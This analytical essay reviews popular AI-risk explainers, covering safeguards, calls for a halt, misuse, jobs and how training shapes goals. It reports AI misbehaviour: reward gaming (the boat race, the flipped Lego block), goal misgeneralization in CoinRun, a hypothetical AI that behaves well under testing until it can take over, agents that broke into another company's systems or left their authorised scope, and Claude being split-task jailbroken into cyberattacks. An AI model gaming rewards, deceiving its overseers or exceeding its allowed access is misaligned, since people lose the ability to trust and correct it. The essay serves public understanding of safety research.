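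*Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* addresses the objection that a reckless team would be too incompetent to be a threat. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that cutting corners often helps a company compete. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years. Boeing's managers played down flaws in the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. Both companies are still very large. These examples show that careless firms can stay in business, but not that one could invent superintelligence first. In both cases, regulators stepped in after the harm was done, which they couldn't do after human extinction.

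### Pinker's food processor

Steven Pinker put the objection about safeguards most bluntly. In *Enlightenment Now*, he argued that engineers develop AI gradually, test it before using it and keep improving its safety, as they do with other technologies. Phil Torres attacked the book in the online magazine Salon, and Pinker replied in a letter, *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), which the biologist Jerry Coyne published on his blog, Why Evolution Is True. Pinker writes that no complex technology pursues one goal regardless of everything else, and that "Even my Cuisinart has a safety guard". He agrees that a machine designed only to make paperclips might wreak havoc, but says that this is exactly why nobody would build one.

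Pinker accuses Stuart Russell and others of a "two-step", in which they imagine an outlandish machine with no obvious safeguards and then announce that it needs safeguards. This is a fair criticism of anyone who offers only the paperclip example. It doesn't apply to Alexander, who adds the obvious safeguards one at a time and argues that each would fail. To answer him, Pinker would have to say which safeguard works. The guard on a food processor is a poor model because an AI, unlike a blade, might look for a way around its safeguards.

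Pinker's argument about testing is stronger, since testing has made many dangerous machines safe. The proponents reply that testing works only if people survive the failures. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Max Valier, an Austrian rocket builder who was killed in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded. His apprentice then developed better precautions. Rocketry improved much as Pinker would expect, but only because the apprentice was still alive to improve it. Urban fears that the first superintelligence humans build will also be their last, and notes that most first versions are buggy.

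If AI develops as gradually as Pinker expects, engineers will see many small failures before they risk a large one. Piper's examples of game-playing programs that cheated support his view as much as hers, because researchers noticed the cheating and nobody was hurt. Those who warn about AI have to show that a much more capable machine would fail in ways that weaker ones didn't reveal. Alexander tries to show this by arguing that a dangerous machine would behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending.

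Pinker also assumes that AI developers have the habits of other engineers. According to *Making Sense of the Death Race*, bridge engineers generally try to keep the chance of serious structural failure over fifty years below 1 in 100,000. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25%, which is at least ten thousand times higher. Amodei's figure is a guess about a whole technology, while bridge engineers can learn from thousands of earlier bridges. Even so, an engineer who thought a bridge was that likely to fail wouldn't open it to traffic, but AI developers have continued their work.

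### If it is so dangerous, why not stop?

This is an obvious question for a newcomer to ask, but Urban is the only one of the three who answers it. He takes up Bostrom's image of humanity as small children playing with a bomb, and says nobody can shoo all the children away because too many governments, companies and laboratories are involved. Many of the techniques don't need much money, so people can work unobserved, and many developers want to keep their progress secret. Urban wants everyone to take their time and be incredibly cautious, but when he thinks about living forever, he admits he would hate for humans to cure death just after he died. This is a separate argument against stopping, which would apply even if stopping were easy, because people could die during a delay whom superintelligence might have saved.

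In his last chapter, Alexander recommends research as the response to the risk. He borrows Bostrom's phrase "philosophy with a deadline" and explains that the deadline is the arrival of superintelligence. He treats that deadline as fixed and never suggests moving it, although it depends on how fast people decide to build.

Piper gives politics more attention. She finds "shockingly little in the way of policy planning" and not much international cooperation. She estimates that about fifty people work full time on technical safety, and notes that the US government has no department for AI. She also reports that I. J. Good, shortly before he died in 2009, thought international competition would make it impossible to keep the machines from taking over, and compared humans to lemmings. Piper doesn't say whether she agrees, and she doesn't discuss a ban or a pause.

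Research alone can't solve the problem the explainers describe. Every team would adopt a safe design if it were also the cheapest and fastest, but if it took an extra year, at least one team might not bother. Piper recognizes this and says someone has to make sure all developers have the motivation and tools to take precautions. That would require much of the same monitoring and agreement as a halt to development, so anyone who thinks a halt is impossible should also doubt that every developer can be made careful.

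### The case for a halt in 2025

In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the online Q and A to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue for a ban on research towards more capable AI. They point out that governments already restrict many technologies. American companies can't enrich uranium without government oversight, and every US state makes hairdressers pass a licensing exam. They think governments regulate too much, and would loosen the rules on housing, medicine and nuclear power. Their ban would let people keep ChatGPT and self-driving cars, and developers of medical AI could continue under supervision.

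To enforce the ban, governments would monitor the specialised chips that advanced AI needs. Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest building off-switches into the chips and preparing emergency shutdowns for large data centres. They admit that this wouldn't be enough on its own, since there might be no warning before a disaster. They think the main obstacle is that people don't yet understand the threat.

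The examples show that governments can slow a technology down, but a worldwide halt is much harder. Hairdressing continues under licensing exams. Uranium is the best comparison, and nine countries have nuclear weapons despite the controls on it. If a ban left nine AI teams instead of 21, each with a 5% risk of a serious lapse, the chance of at least one lapse would fall from 66% to 37%. That is a great improvement by the explainers' standards, but not by those of Yudkowsky and Soares, who believe that any team using something like today's methods would cause a catastrophe.

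The belief that even the most careful team would fail is the most important difference from the earlier texts. Urban thought that enough smart people might work out how to build a friendly superintelligence, so it made sense to ask for caution and research. If no team could succeed, only a halt would help. The case for a total ban therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to give AI the right goals, which Lawfare's reviewer considered an open question.

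Enforcement also looked easier by 2025. Urban had imagined rivals working cheaply and out of sight, but the most advanced systems now needed huge data centres, which are hard to hide. Yudkowsky and Soares note that most people don't have dozens of top AI chips at home. Enforcement would be harder if later methods needed fewer chips.

The public had changed too. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that in 2015, before anyone had seen ChatGPT, people who talked seriously about extinction got puzzled looks. By the time of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they could report in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* that various officials in Washington shared their concerns but couldn't act without many more officials, at home and abroad, joining them. Urban praised the book as possibly "the most important book of our time". He was willing to recommend a book that argues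 for a halt, though his praise doesn't show that he now thinks one is possible.

### Have developers held back?

Some developers now say openly that they want to slow down. According to Axios's *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a September 2026 post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, drew over 110 million views. In it, he accused the leading labs of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on giving AI systems the right goals) at Anthropic, agreed with him. Axios's *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. A few days later, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Altman said he agreed.

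Developers have acted as well as talked. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer after its agents broke into another company's systems. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of a model that didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. We would expect this behaviour if no developer would release a machine it couldn't control. But the summer pause was short and came after the harm.

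Competition has also weakened at least one promise to pause AI development. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Competition was also a reason Robotica's engineers connected Turry to the internet.

David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that developers want something to defuse the race but generally don't believe that is possible, according to the record on openparliament.ca. The US government has given them little reason to change their minds. In late September President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Days later he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce it, and developers in other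 countries didn't sign.

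## Why did misuse and lost jobs get so little space?

Many newcomers to AI risk worry less about well-meaning developers, like those at Urban's fictional company Robotica, than about dictators and terrorists misusing AI, or about a machine doing their job for less. Urban, Alexander and Piper all knew that people could misuse AI, and Urban mentions unemployment. They gave these worries little space mainly because they were writing about a machine that nobody could control. If such a machine is coming, it hardly matters who owns it or what it does to wages. That reasoning doesn't apply to weaker machines that do what a criminal or an employer asks.

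### The Jafar Scenario

On Wait But Why, Urban raises misuse when he asks who or what will control a superintelligence, and what they will want. He calls control by a malicious person, group or government the Jafar Scenario, after the villain who gets hold of the genie in Disney's *Aladdin*. His examples are ISIS having a few genius engineers, and Iran or North Korea stumbling on a key improvement. He agrees that this would be bad, but he reports that most experts worry more that the builders of the first superintelligence will rush and lose control of it, and that bad people would have as much trouble containing it as good people.

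If that is right, a superintelligence built by ISIS is about as dangerous as one built by Robotica, and readers can focus on the machine rather than its owner. Urban doesn't name the experts, though, and he changes the question slightly. He says they believe a malicious owner could do "horrific damage" but don't think this is the most likely way for everyone to die. But if the first superintelligence could rule forever, as he believes, so could a dictator who kept control of it. By Urban's definition, that would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. His reply therefore depends entirely on the claim that the dictator would lose control.

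### Dr. Evil and Dr. Amoral

Alexander's FAQ similarly blames the enemy government, not the AI, for any superweapons the government gets from it. He had defended this view at more length in December 2015, shortly after Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI. They planned to share its work freely so that no single company would control advanced AI. The journalist Steven Levy asked them whether this would also empower Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most people are good, and that many AIs could probably stop the occasional bad actor.

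Alexander thought that asking who might misuse a superintelligence was the wrong question. In Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?*, he writes that if Dr. Evil used a superintelligence, the correct response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because anyone having usable control over the first superintelligence would be better than we have any right to expect.

Alexander is more afraid of Dr. Amoral, who has no evil plan but doesn't worry about safety and wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes his designs, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the machine on during the years Dr. Good spends testing. Alexander compares this to an alternative history in which wealthy idealists in the 1920s fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can make from Model T parts, and send the instructions to every household. A small mistake in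 building one can destroy half the planet, and the whole planet is destroyed within a week.

The argument assumes that AI will improve very quickly and that people won't be able to control it. Alexander acknowledges both assumptions and considers what would follow if either were false.

| | People can control the AI | People can't control the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves slowly | It matters who controls it, and OpenAI's plan to share it makes the most sense | Not discussed |
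| AI improves very fast | Dr. Evil is a real worry, and researchers shouldn't give him their work | The owner's intentions hardly matter, and Dr. Amoral is the danger |

Misuse is unimportant in only one of the three cases he discusses. He thinks that case is serious enough to outweigh the others, which is reasonable, but the later FAQ leaves out this explanation.

Alexander also considers the more familiar worries about a slow, controllable AI, and makes fun of most of them. He says a monopoly might lose to competitors, as Microsoft Windows did to Apple and Google, and that the government can regulate AI if somebody uses it to exploit people. He finds it odd to worry that AI will make the rich richer and the poor poorer, because software costs almost nothing to copy and companies already give away very complex programs.

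That last reply covers only people's interests as customers. An accountant can enjoy free software, but if it does accounts as well as she does, its low price makes her position worse. His faith in regulation also assumes that the government won't misuse AI itself.

Alexander's FAQ also raises the worry that the CEO of Google could tell an obedient superintelligence to take over the world. The better researchers get at controlling AI, the more its owner's intentions matter. Suppose there is a 90% chance that nobody can control the first superintelligence, and that a controllable one has a 10% chance of serving someone terrible. The total chance of disaster is then 91%, with misuse contributing only 1 percentage point. If research cuts the chance of losing control to 30%, the total falls to 37%, but the chance of a disaster caused by misuse rises to 7%, almost a fifth of the total. It made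 sense to put control first in 2016, when almost nobody was working on it, but anyone who hoped the research would succeed also had a reason to think about who would direct the AI.

### Piper's examples from the present

Piper says more than Urban or Alexander about the harm AI was already doing. In the copy of her article on TheWAY, she explains that a program trained to predict which convicts will reoffend learns from a justice system biased against black people and people on low incomes, so its predictions will probably be biased too. She adds that making a website more addictive can increase a company's revenue but hurt its users. Rosie Campbell, whom she cites, considers these small versions of the main worry about general AI, which is the gap between instructions and intentions.

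Software that keeps people on a site for profit is a mild case of people using an obedient system against others, though Piper presented it as a case of a system missing its makers' intentions. A company that tells its software to keep people on the site, and profits when they stay, is getting what it wanted. The harm comes from a conflict between the company and its users, and software that followed the company's wishes perfectly would make it worse.

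She treats governments similarly. She mentions Vladimir Putin's interest in AI and China's investments when listing developers who may or may not be careful, but doesn't discuss what either government might do with a system that worked. She mentions jobs only in passing, when she says that engineers who automate other people's work joke that much of their own could be automated too. She uses the joke to introduce AI that improves itself, and doesn't return to the people whose work the engineers automate.

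Piper gives a reason for concentrating on the distant danger. She compares AI research to a world where almost all climate scientists work on today's droughts and fires and only a tiny team forecasts the future. She is talking about problems such as biased algorithms, but the same reasoning could apply to misuse and jobs. It is a good reason to fund the neglected work, but a weaker one for leaving the other problems out of an introduction for people who have just asked what AI is.

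### Weaker machines that obey

The people in Urban's Jafar Scenario build a superintelligence themselves. Most criminals don't build their own tools or need the most powerful ones. They could use a much weaker system that somebody else had made and that reliably did as they asked. The claim that bad people would lose control of a superintelligence doesn't address the misuse of these weaker systems.

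Urban had the premises for this argument. Shortly before the Jafar Scenario, he describes Bostrom's comparison of inventions to marbles drawn from an urn. Most are white and harmless, some are red and do damage, and a black one would cause extinction. Nuclear weapons weren't black, but Urban says that if they had been easy to make, terrorists would have bombed humanity back to the Stone Age. By that reasoning, people are safe partly because terrorists don't know how to make the worst weapons. An AI system that could teach them would weaken this protection, even if it were no smarter than the experts who could already make such weapons.

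Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) examined this kind of danger in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, ten months before Piper's article. The 26 authors included Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI. They considered only technology that had at least been demonstrated or was plausible within five years. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, allow new kinds of attack, and make attacks more precise and harder to trace. Their examples include weapons made from consumer drones, faked voices, and governments that use AI to watch and manipulate their own citizens.

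Brundage and colleagues' clearest example is spear phishing, in which a fraudster tailors a message to a particular victim. Suppose one person can research and write 16 such messages in a day, and one in ten works. That makes one or two victims. If the fraudster instead sends 10,000 identical messages and one in 10,000 works, there is one victim. But if an AI system can write 10,000 tailored messages in a day, and only one in twenty works because they are a little worse than a person's, there are 500 victims. These numbers are invented, but they show why Brundage and colleagues expected automation to weaken the trade-off between an attack's scale and its success rate. The program doesn't have to be very intelligent or have any goal of its own.

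They also thought AI would probably play a central role in many security problems well before it could outperform humans at everything. If so, misuse deserved attention because it would come first, whatever happened later. But they left open how bad things would get and whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the long run. Altman's answer to Levy depends on who has that advantage. Many good AIs can stop Dr. Evil's if defence is easier, but it may not help much that most people are good if a single successful attack can kill millions.

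Urban and Alexander have a partial excuse, because writers who learned about AI from safety research would naturally pass over crime. Brundage and colleagues wrote that this research had focused on unintended harm, and that nobody had yet analysed AI and malicious intent comprehensively. Piper had their report and mentioned it, but didn't tell readers what was in it.

At least one early reader of Bostrom's book wanted more attention to the present. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, praised the book highly but thought it offered few concrete suggestions for society. He wrote that AI already affected billions of people every day, so governing it more democratically might be important whether or not superintelligence ever arrived. Three years later he was the lead author of the report on misuse.

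### Bostrom's horses

Urban mentions soaring unemployment in half a sentence, then says that existential risk is "the only thing we should be obsessing over". In a note, he adds that if people survive and a superintelligence takes most of their jobs, the world will be so efficient that wealth will surge. He expects that some system of redistribution will then "inevitably" support the unemployed. He reports Bostrom's view that everyone would be owed a share, since everyone bears the risk of developing the superintelligence.

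Urban is probably right that the world could afford it. In 2015 the world economy produced about $75 trillion a year for 7.3 billion people. If AI made it ten times larger, a tenth of the output would be enough to pay every person about $10,000 a year. But that might not happen. Workers have often won a share of new wealth because employers needed them, and in Urban's scenario employers no longer would. People who had a vote could still use it to support redistribution.

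Bostrom was much less comforting about what would happen without redistribution. Chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* has sections on wages and unemployment and on capital and welfare. Its central comparison, included in a long extract on the blog Afflictor, is between workers and horses. Carriages and ploughs made horses more productive and increased demand for them, but cars and tractors later replaced them. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s, and owners sold many of those they no longer needed to be made into dog food and glue. Bostrom argues that machines have so far mostly raised human wages but could later replace human workers altogether. If wages then fell below what a person needs to live, those with no other income could starve. Some people might keep their jobs because customers like to buy from humans, much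 as horses survive because people enjoy riding them.

*Superintelligence 17*, a summary written for an online reading group in the same month as Urban's posts, sets out the conditions for this. Machines that can replace people must be cheap and arrive quickly, regulation must be light, and property rights must be strong. Capital, including the machines, then earns all the income, so its owners become very rich, while everyone else may depend on charity or redistribution. One suggested remedy is to give every citizen a portfolio of shares at 18, so that people whose work loses its value still receive dividends.

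*Superintelligence 17* quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected machines to keep making human work more valuable, although different people would benefit. Those who worked well with machines would become very rich and pay others for personal services such as coaching and encouragement. That might be true for a long time, but it is harder to believe once machines can coach too, unless clients insist on a human.

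None of the three explainers uses Bostrom's comparison of human workers to horses, although it is vivid and easy to follow. The most likely reason is that the comparison appears in Chapter 11, which is about what he calls multipolar scenarios, in which no single agent takes over the world. The explainers describe a scenario in which one superintelligence defeats everyone, leaving no human workers.

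That choice was open to dispute. According to *Superintelligence 17*, Bostrom's brief treatment of multipolar outcomes probably didn't reflect a wider consensus that they were less likely or less important. The economist Robin Hanson was the best-known advocate of the opposite view. Brundage quotes his argument that intelligence is a collection of many separate skills, so there is no one place to improve it and no plausible way for one project to race ahead of the rest of the world. If Hanson was right, wages were relevant to the main problem of advanced AI and might have been a large part of it.

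### Didn't newspapers already cover jobs?

The best defence of the explainers is that their readers had already heard about automation. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated that about 47% of US employment was at risk from computers. Frey and Osborne, with other researchers, judged whether each of 70 occupations could be automated. They trained a statistical model on these judgements and the skills the jobs required, then used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. "At risk" meant that computers might become able to do the job within a decade or two, not that employers would replace the workers.

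Osborne and Frey's estimate became famous. Oxford's submission to REF, the British assessment of university research, claims that their work "rekindled a worldwide debate about automation". Universities write these submissions to get credit for their influence, but the work did attract wide attention. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn got a very different result by looking at the tasks that individual workers did, instead of treating everyone in an occupation alike. They put the share of highly automatable jobs at about 9% across 21 OECD countries. By April 2018 the disagreement was large enough that Osborne and Frey (2018) returned to their estimate, and to the numerous studies that had followed it, in *Automation and the future of work*.

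Alexander knew about technological unemployment within a few months of publishing his FAQ, if not before. That was when he attended a conference on AI at Asilomar in California. He wrote in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) that most of the economists there seemed convinced that technological unemployment was real, important and already happening. Some of them cited a paper that had found "large and robust negative effects of robots on employment and wages".

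The defence works fairly well for jobs, since a blogger with a few thousand words has good reason to use them on the less familiar danger. But most of the public debate was about which jobs computers might take in the next decade or two. Bostrom asked what would happen to people who work for a living once machines could do almost everything more cheaply. The explainers were introducing readers to those machines, so they were unusually well placed to cover his question, and a paragraph would have been enough to do it.

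The defence is much weaker for misuse, because there was no comparable public debate about criminals using AI. Brundage and colleagues found that even experts had given the subject little systematic attention. By Piper's argument for focusing on neglected problems, misuse deserved more space than it got.

### Misuse and jobs in 2025 and 2026

Later surveys of the field regularly cover both misuse and lost jobs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio chaired, sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts cyberattacks, manipulation, and biological and chemical weapons under malicious use, and the effect on jobs under systemic risks. Loss of control, the main subject of the explainers, comes under malfunctions, next to ordinary unreliability. The report shows how much of the subject the explainers left out, though not that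 they chose the wrong danger, since it doesn't rank the groups by importance.

A later case looks much like what Brundage and colleagues had predicted. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. The attackers told Claude that it was helping a security firm with defensive tests, and divided the work into small steps that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. These are the company's own figures. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work. The attackers' control was therefore imperfect, but they didn't need it to be perfect, and they didn't lose control of the machine the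 way Urban had predicted bad owners would.

The evidence on jobs is mixed, especially for young people. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", doesn't describe a general collapse in work. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard used Danish records up to 2024 to compare workers who had adopted chatbots with those who hadn't. They found no significant effect on pay or hours in any of the 11 occupations they studied, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1%.

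The two findings can both be true. The Danish study mainly followed people who already had jobs, and an employer can keep its existing staff while hiring fewer beginners. Its records also end earlier, before many of the more capable systems existed. But higher interest rates and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom also hurt young people in fields such as software, and it is hard to separate those causes from AI. The studies show that the effects of AI on work became a practical question long before superintelligence, and the explainers gave readers little help with it. Neither study is evidence about Bostrom's horses, since today's systems still can't replace most workers.

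Some researchers now object to treating extinction and nearer harms as rival concerns. In *machines of ruthless efficiency*, Carlini places them on the same spectrum and asks people worried about either to take the other more seriously. An explainer written that way could begin with a fraudster who uses an obedient program and go on to a program that stops obeying. The two problems still need different remedies, because making programs perfectly obedient would solve the second problem but make the fraud worse.

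### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Critics of the explainers' approach often make the stronger complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is doing now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in a 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments in the United States and Britain, with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read news headlines describing AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read headlines about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then asked participants how worried they were about various risks.

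The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones. These results count against the idea that an explainer about extinction makes its readers indifferent to fraud or unemployment.

The experiments are less informative about Urban's readers, because reading a few headlines is a much weaker experience than spending an hour or more with an author who says that only one danger deserves your obsession. The experiments also measured what people said they worried about, not what they did afterwards. Alexander and Piper both wanted more people to work on controlling AI, and a donor with a fixed budget or a researcher choosing a career has to choose among the problems they worry about. If their articles drew effort away from misuse or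 jobs, the effect would show up in those choices, which a survey of the general public wouldn't detect.

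## Why did the explainers describe programmed goals and not machine learning training?

The explainers left out misuse and jobs to focus on machines with their own goals, but they said much less about where those goals would come from. In most of their examples, a programmer writes down the goal and the machine pursues it.

Urban is the bluntest, writing on Wait But Why that an AI's motivation is "whatever we programmed its motivation to be". His examples are a GPS, whose goal is to give efficient directions, and Watson, IBM's quiz-answering computer. He expects a superintelligence to lack empathy unless someone codes it in, and he thinks almost any AI will become dangerous unless its makers have coded it carefully from the start.

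Urban's own story doesn't quite fit this. Turry's programmed goal is to write as many notes as possible, but it also learns from GOOD and BAD ratings that depend only on how a note looks. Urban doesn't discuss what those ratings would teach it. A machine trained only on the ratings would have no obvious reason to cover the Earth in paper, and might instead learn to hold a copy of a good note in front of its camera.

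In the *Superintelligence FAQ*, Alexander's machines get their goals from commands or programming, and he calls the possible solutions "goal architectures". He often mentions AlphaGo, which learned from human games and by playing against itself, but he uses it mainly to show how quickly machines improve. He discusses learning from rewards only after his main argument, in the closing list of research problems, where he asks how a machine can be "stably reinforced". This is a real problem with training, because a learner might find a way to raise its reward signal directly without doing anything useful, much as a person might take heroin.

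Piper comes much closer to describing machine learning training. In the copy on TheWAY, she explains that programmers used to write rules by hand for finding edges in pictures or judging chess positions, and that newer systems learn to do such things themselves. She mentions deep learning, says that a system's goals come from its "training environment", and warns that people are building systems they don't understand. But she doesn't explain what happens during training, and when she describes how AI might kill everyone, she returns to a machine that someone has given the goal of estimating a number.

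### How training works

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. An engineer who wants to predict taxi fares might build a model with one parameter, the price per mile, and start it at an arbitrary $1. The engineer has one example, a two-mile trip that cost $6. The model predicts $2, which is $4 too low. Squaring the error gives a score of 16, where lower is better.

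The training program then calculates how the score would change if the parameter were slightly higher. In this case the score would improve, so the program raises the parameter, taking a bigger step when the score is changing faster. Then it repeats the process.

| Adjustments so far | Price per mile | Predicted fare | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | $2.00 | 16.00 |
| 1 | $1.80 | $3.60 | 5.76 |
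| 2 | $2.28 | $4.56 | 2.07 |
| 3 | $2.57 | $5.14 | 0.75 |

The price settles at $3, although nobody typed that number in. This method is called gradient descent. Cold Takes' *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* illustrates a cruder method with tic-tac-toe. The engineer starts with a random strategy, changes a few moves at random until a new version beats the old one, and repeats this until the strategy is good. A large modern model has billions of parameters, but engineers still train it by scoring its behaviour and adjusting those parameters. If the model acts in a world, for example by playing a game, the score is usually the total reward it collects, and the method is called reinforcement learning.

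When training ends, the parameters stop changing and the score no longer affects what the model does, so its behaviour in a new situation depends on the parameters it ended up with. The taxi model fits its only example, a two-mile trip for $6, perfectly. But suppose the city actually charges $2 to get in and $2 a mile. The two-mile trip still costs $6, but a ten-mile trip costs $22 and the model predicts $30.

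### The coin and the boat

The same thing can happen with goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent (a program that acts) to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else scored. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so an agent that aimed for the coin would have earned the same score as one that aimed for the right-hand end.

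The researchers then put the coin, which was worth 10 points, in random places. The trained agent still dodged enemies competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The agent still picked up many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same experiment, reports that a normally trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent that ignored the coin got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

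The coin experiment went wrong even though the score was right, but OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat race in which the score itself was at fault. The game, CoastRunners, gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progressing around it. OpenAI's agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average about 20% higher than human players.

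| | Boat race | Coin game |
|---|---|---|
| What the designers wanted | Finish the race quickly | Collect the coin |
| What earned points | Hitting targets | Collecting the coin |
| What the agent did | Circled in a lagoon | Ran to the right-hand end |
| How it scored | Higher than people | Well in training, badly once the coin moved |
| What would help | Points for finishing | Training levels with the coin in different places |

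*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes these two kinds of problem. Outer alignment means making the score match what people want. Inner alignment means making a system's own goal match the score. The paper had already described a hypothetical experiment like the coin game. An agent trained in mazes with red doors might learn to look for doors or for red things.

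Hubinger and colleagues also point out that a trained system may have no goal at all. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because somebody designed it to, but it isn't trying to do anything. They apply the idea of inner alignment only to systems that search among possible actions or plans for those that best meet some objective of their own. The explainers generally assume that an advanced AI will be such a system.

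Hubinger and colleagues were particularly concerned that a system might understand the score well enough to earn it, but do so only as a means to some other goal. Alexander's machine that behaves well during tests so that it can take over later is much like this, except that a programmer gave it its goal. Hubinger and colleagues argued that training could produce such a machine without anyone choosing the hidden goal, though this was speculative in 2019.

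The coin problem was easy to reduce. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels helped greatly. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level, and their agent learned to find coins anywhere. But these fixes worked because the researchers knew the coin would move. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had given it no reason to prefer colour to shape, and designers who had meant "line" might not have thought to test for this.

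### Which examples were available?

Urban had none of these examples in January 2015. He could have described training in general terms, since DeepMind had shown in 2013 that a program could learn Atari games from the screen and the score.

Alexander had a better source available in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which came out in June, three months before his FAQ. The paper describes five practical problems and illustrates them with an office cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision. It might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster, or try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet to see what happens. Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor, even if the reward was right.

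Alexander could have used the robot, which is as easy to picture as his cancer machine and much closer to the systems engineers were building. But it wouldn't have persuaded anyone that humanity might die out, and Amodei and colleagues didn't intend it to. They wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and thought that doing so could make the discussion speculative and imprecise.

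OpenAI published the boat race in December 2016, too late for Alexander but two years before Piper's article. Piper could also have used *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which presented small test worlds where a hidden measure tracked how well an agent did what the researchers wanted. If an agent could earn its reward while doing badly on the hidden measure, the reward was wrong. If the reward matched the hidden measure and the agent still failed, the problem was robustness, such as coping with a change in its surroundings.

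Piper quoted the 2016 paper twice without giving its title. She also took her examples of cheating programs from a list that Victoria Krakovna had started in April 2018. In one example, a program gained points by falsely entering its name as the owner of valuable items.

But Piper's examples all show programs exploiting a badly designed score or a bug. None illustrates her more interesting claim, that a system pursues a goal it learned during training. She could hardly have included an example of that, because Hubinger and colleagues published their paper on the problem six months after her article, and Langosco and colleagues describe their 2021 experiments as the first to demonstrate this kind of failure.

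*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) explains why such exploits matter more as AI improves. It describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The arm's reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block upside down instead. A less capable learning program might never have found that trick, and its failures might have been closer to what the designers wanted. The example supports the explainers' view that greater intelligence can make a flawed goal more dangerous, and unlike the story of Turry, it comes from a real experiment.

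### Objections from people who train models

A reader who learns that Turry's makers wrote a careless goal will naturally suggest writing a better one. A better score would have fixed the boat race, but the coin game already had the right score, and the agent still learned the wrong goal in training. Because the explainers left out training, they missed this problem, which is one of the better reasons to worry.

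The explainers also left some technical objections unanswered. According to a reader's summary, *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, a 2023 post by AI researcher Quintin Pope, argues that human values develop as many general goals, not as one obsession, and that AI systems could develop theirs in a similar way. Human data also has far more examples of people pursuing complicated goals than single-minded ones. Pope thinks people could probably make one of Yudkowsky's examples, a machine whose only aim is to duplicate a strawberry, but they would have to start with a system that had more general goals and then narrow them. He holds this view even though he is more optimistic than Yudkowsky that today's methods will lead to general AI.

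The coin experiment gives Pope some support. One part of the agent's network chose its moves, while another estimated how much reward was coming. Langosco and colleagues found that the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, a direction for the first and a location for the second. This agent is very different from Alexander's machine, which has a single clear goal and plans everything around it.

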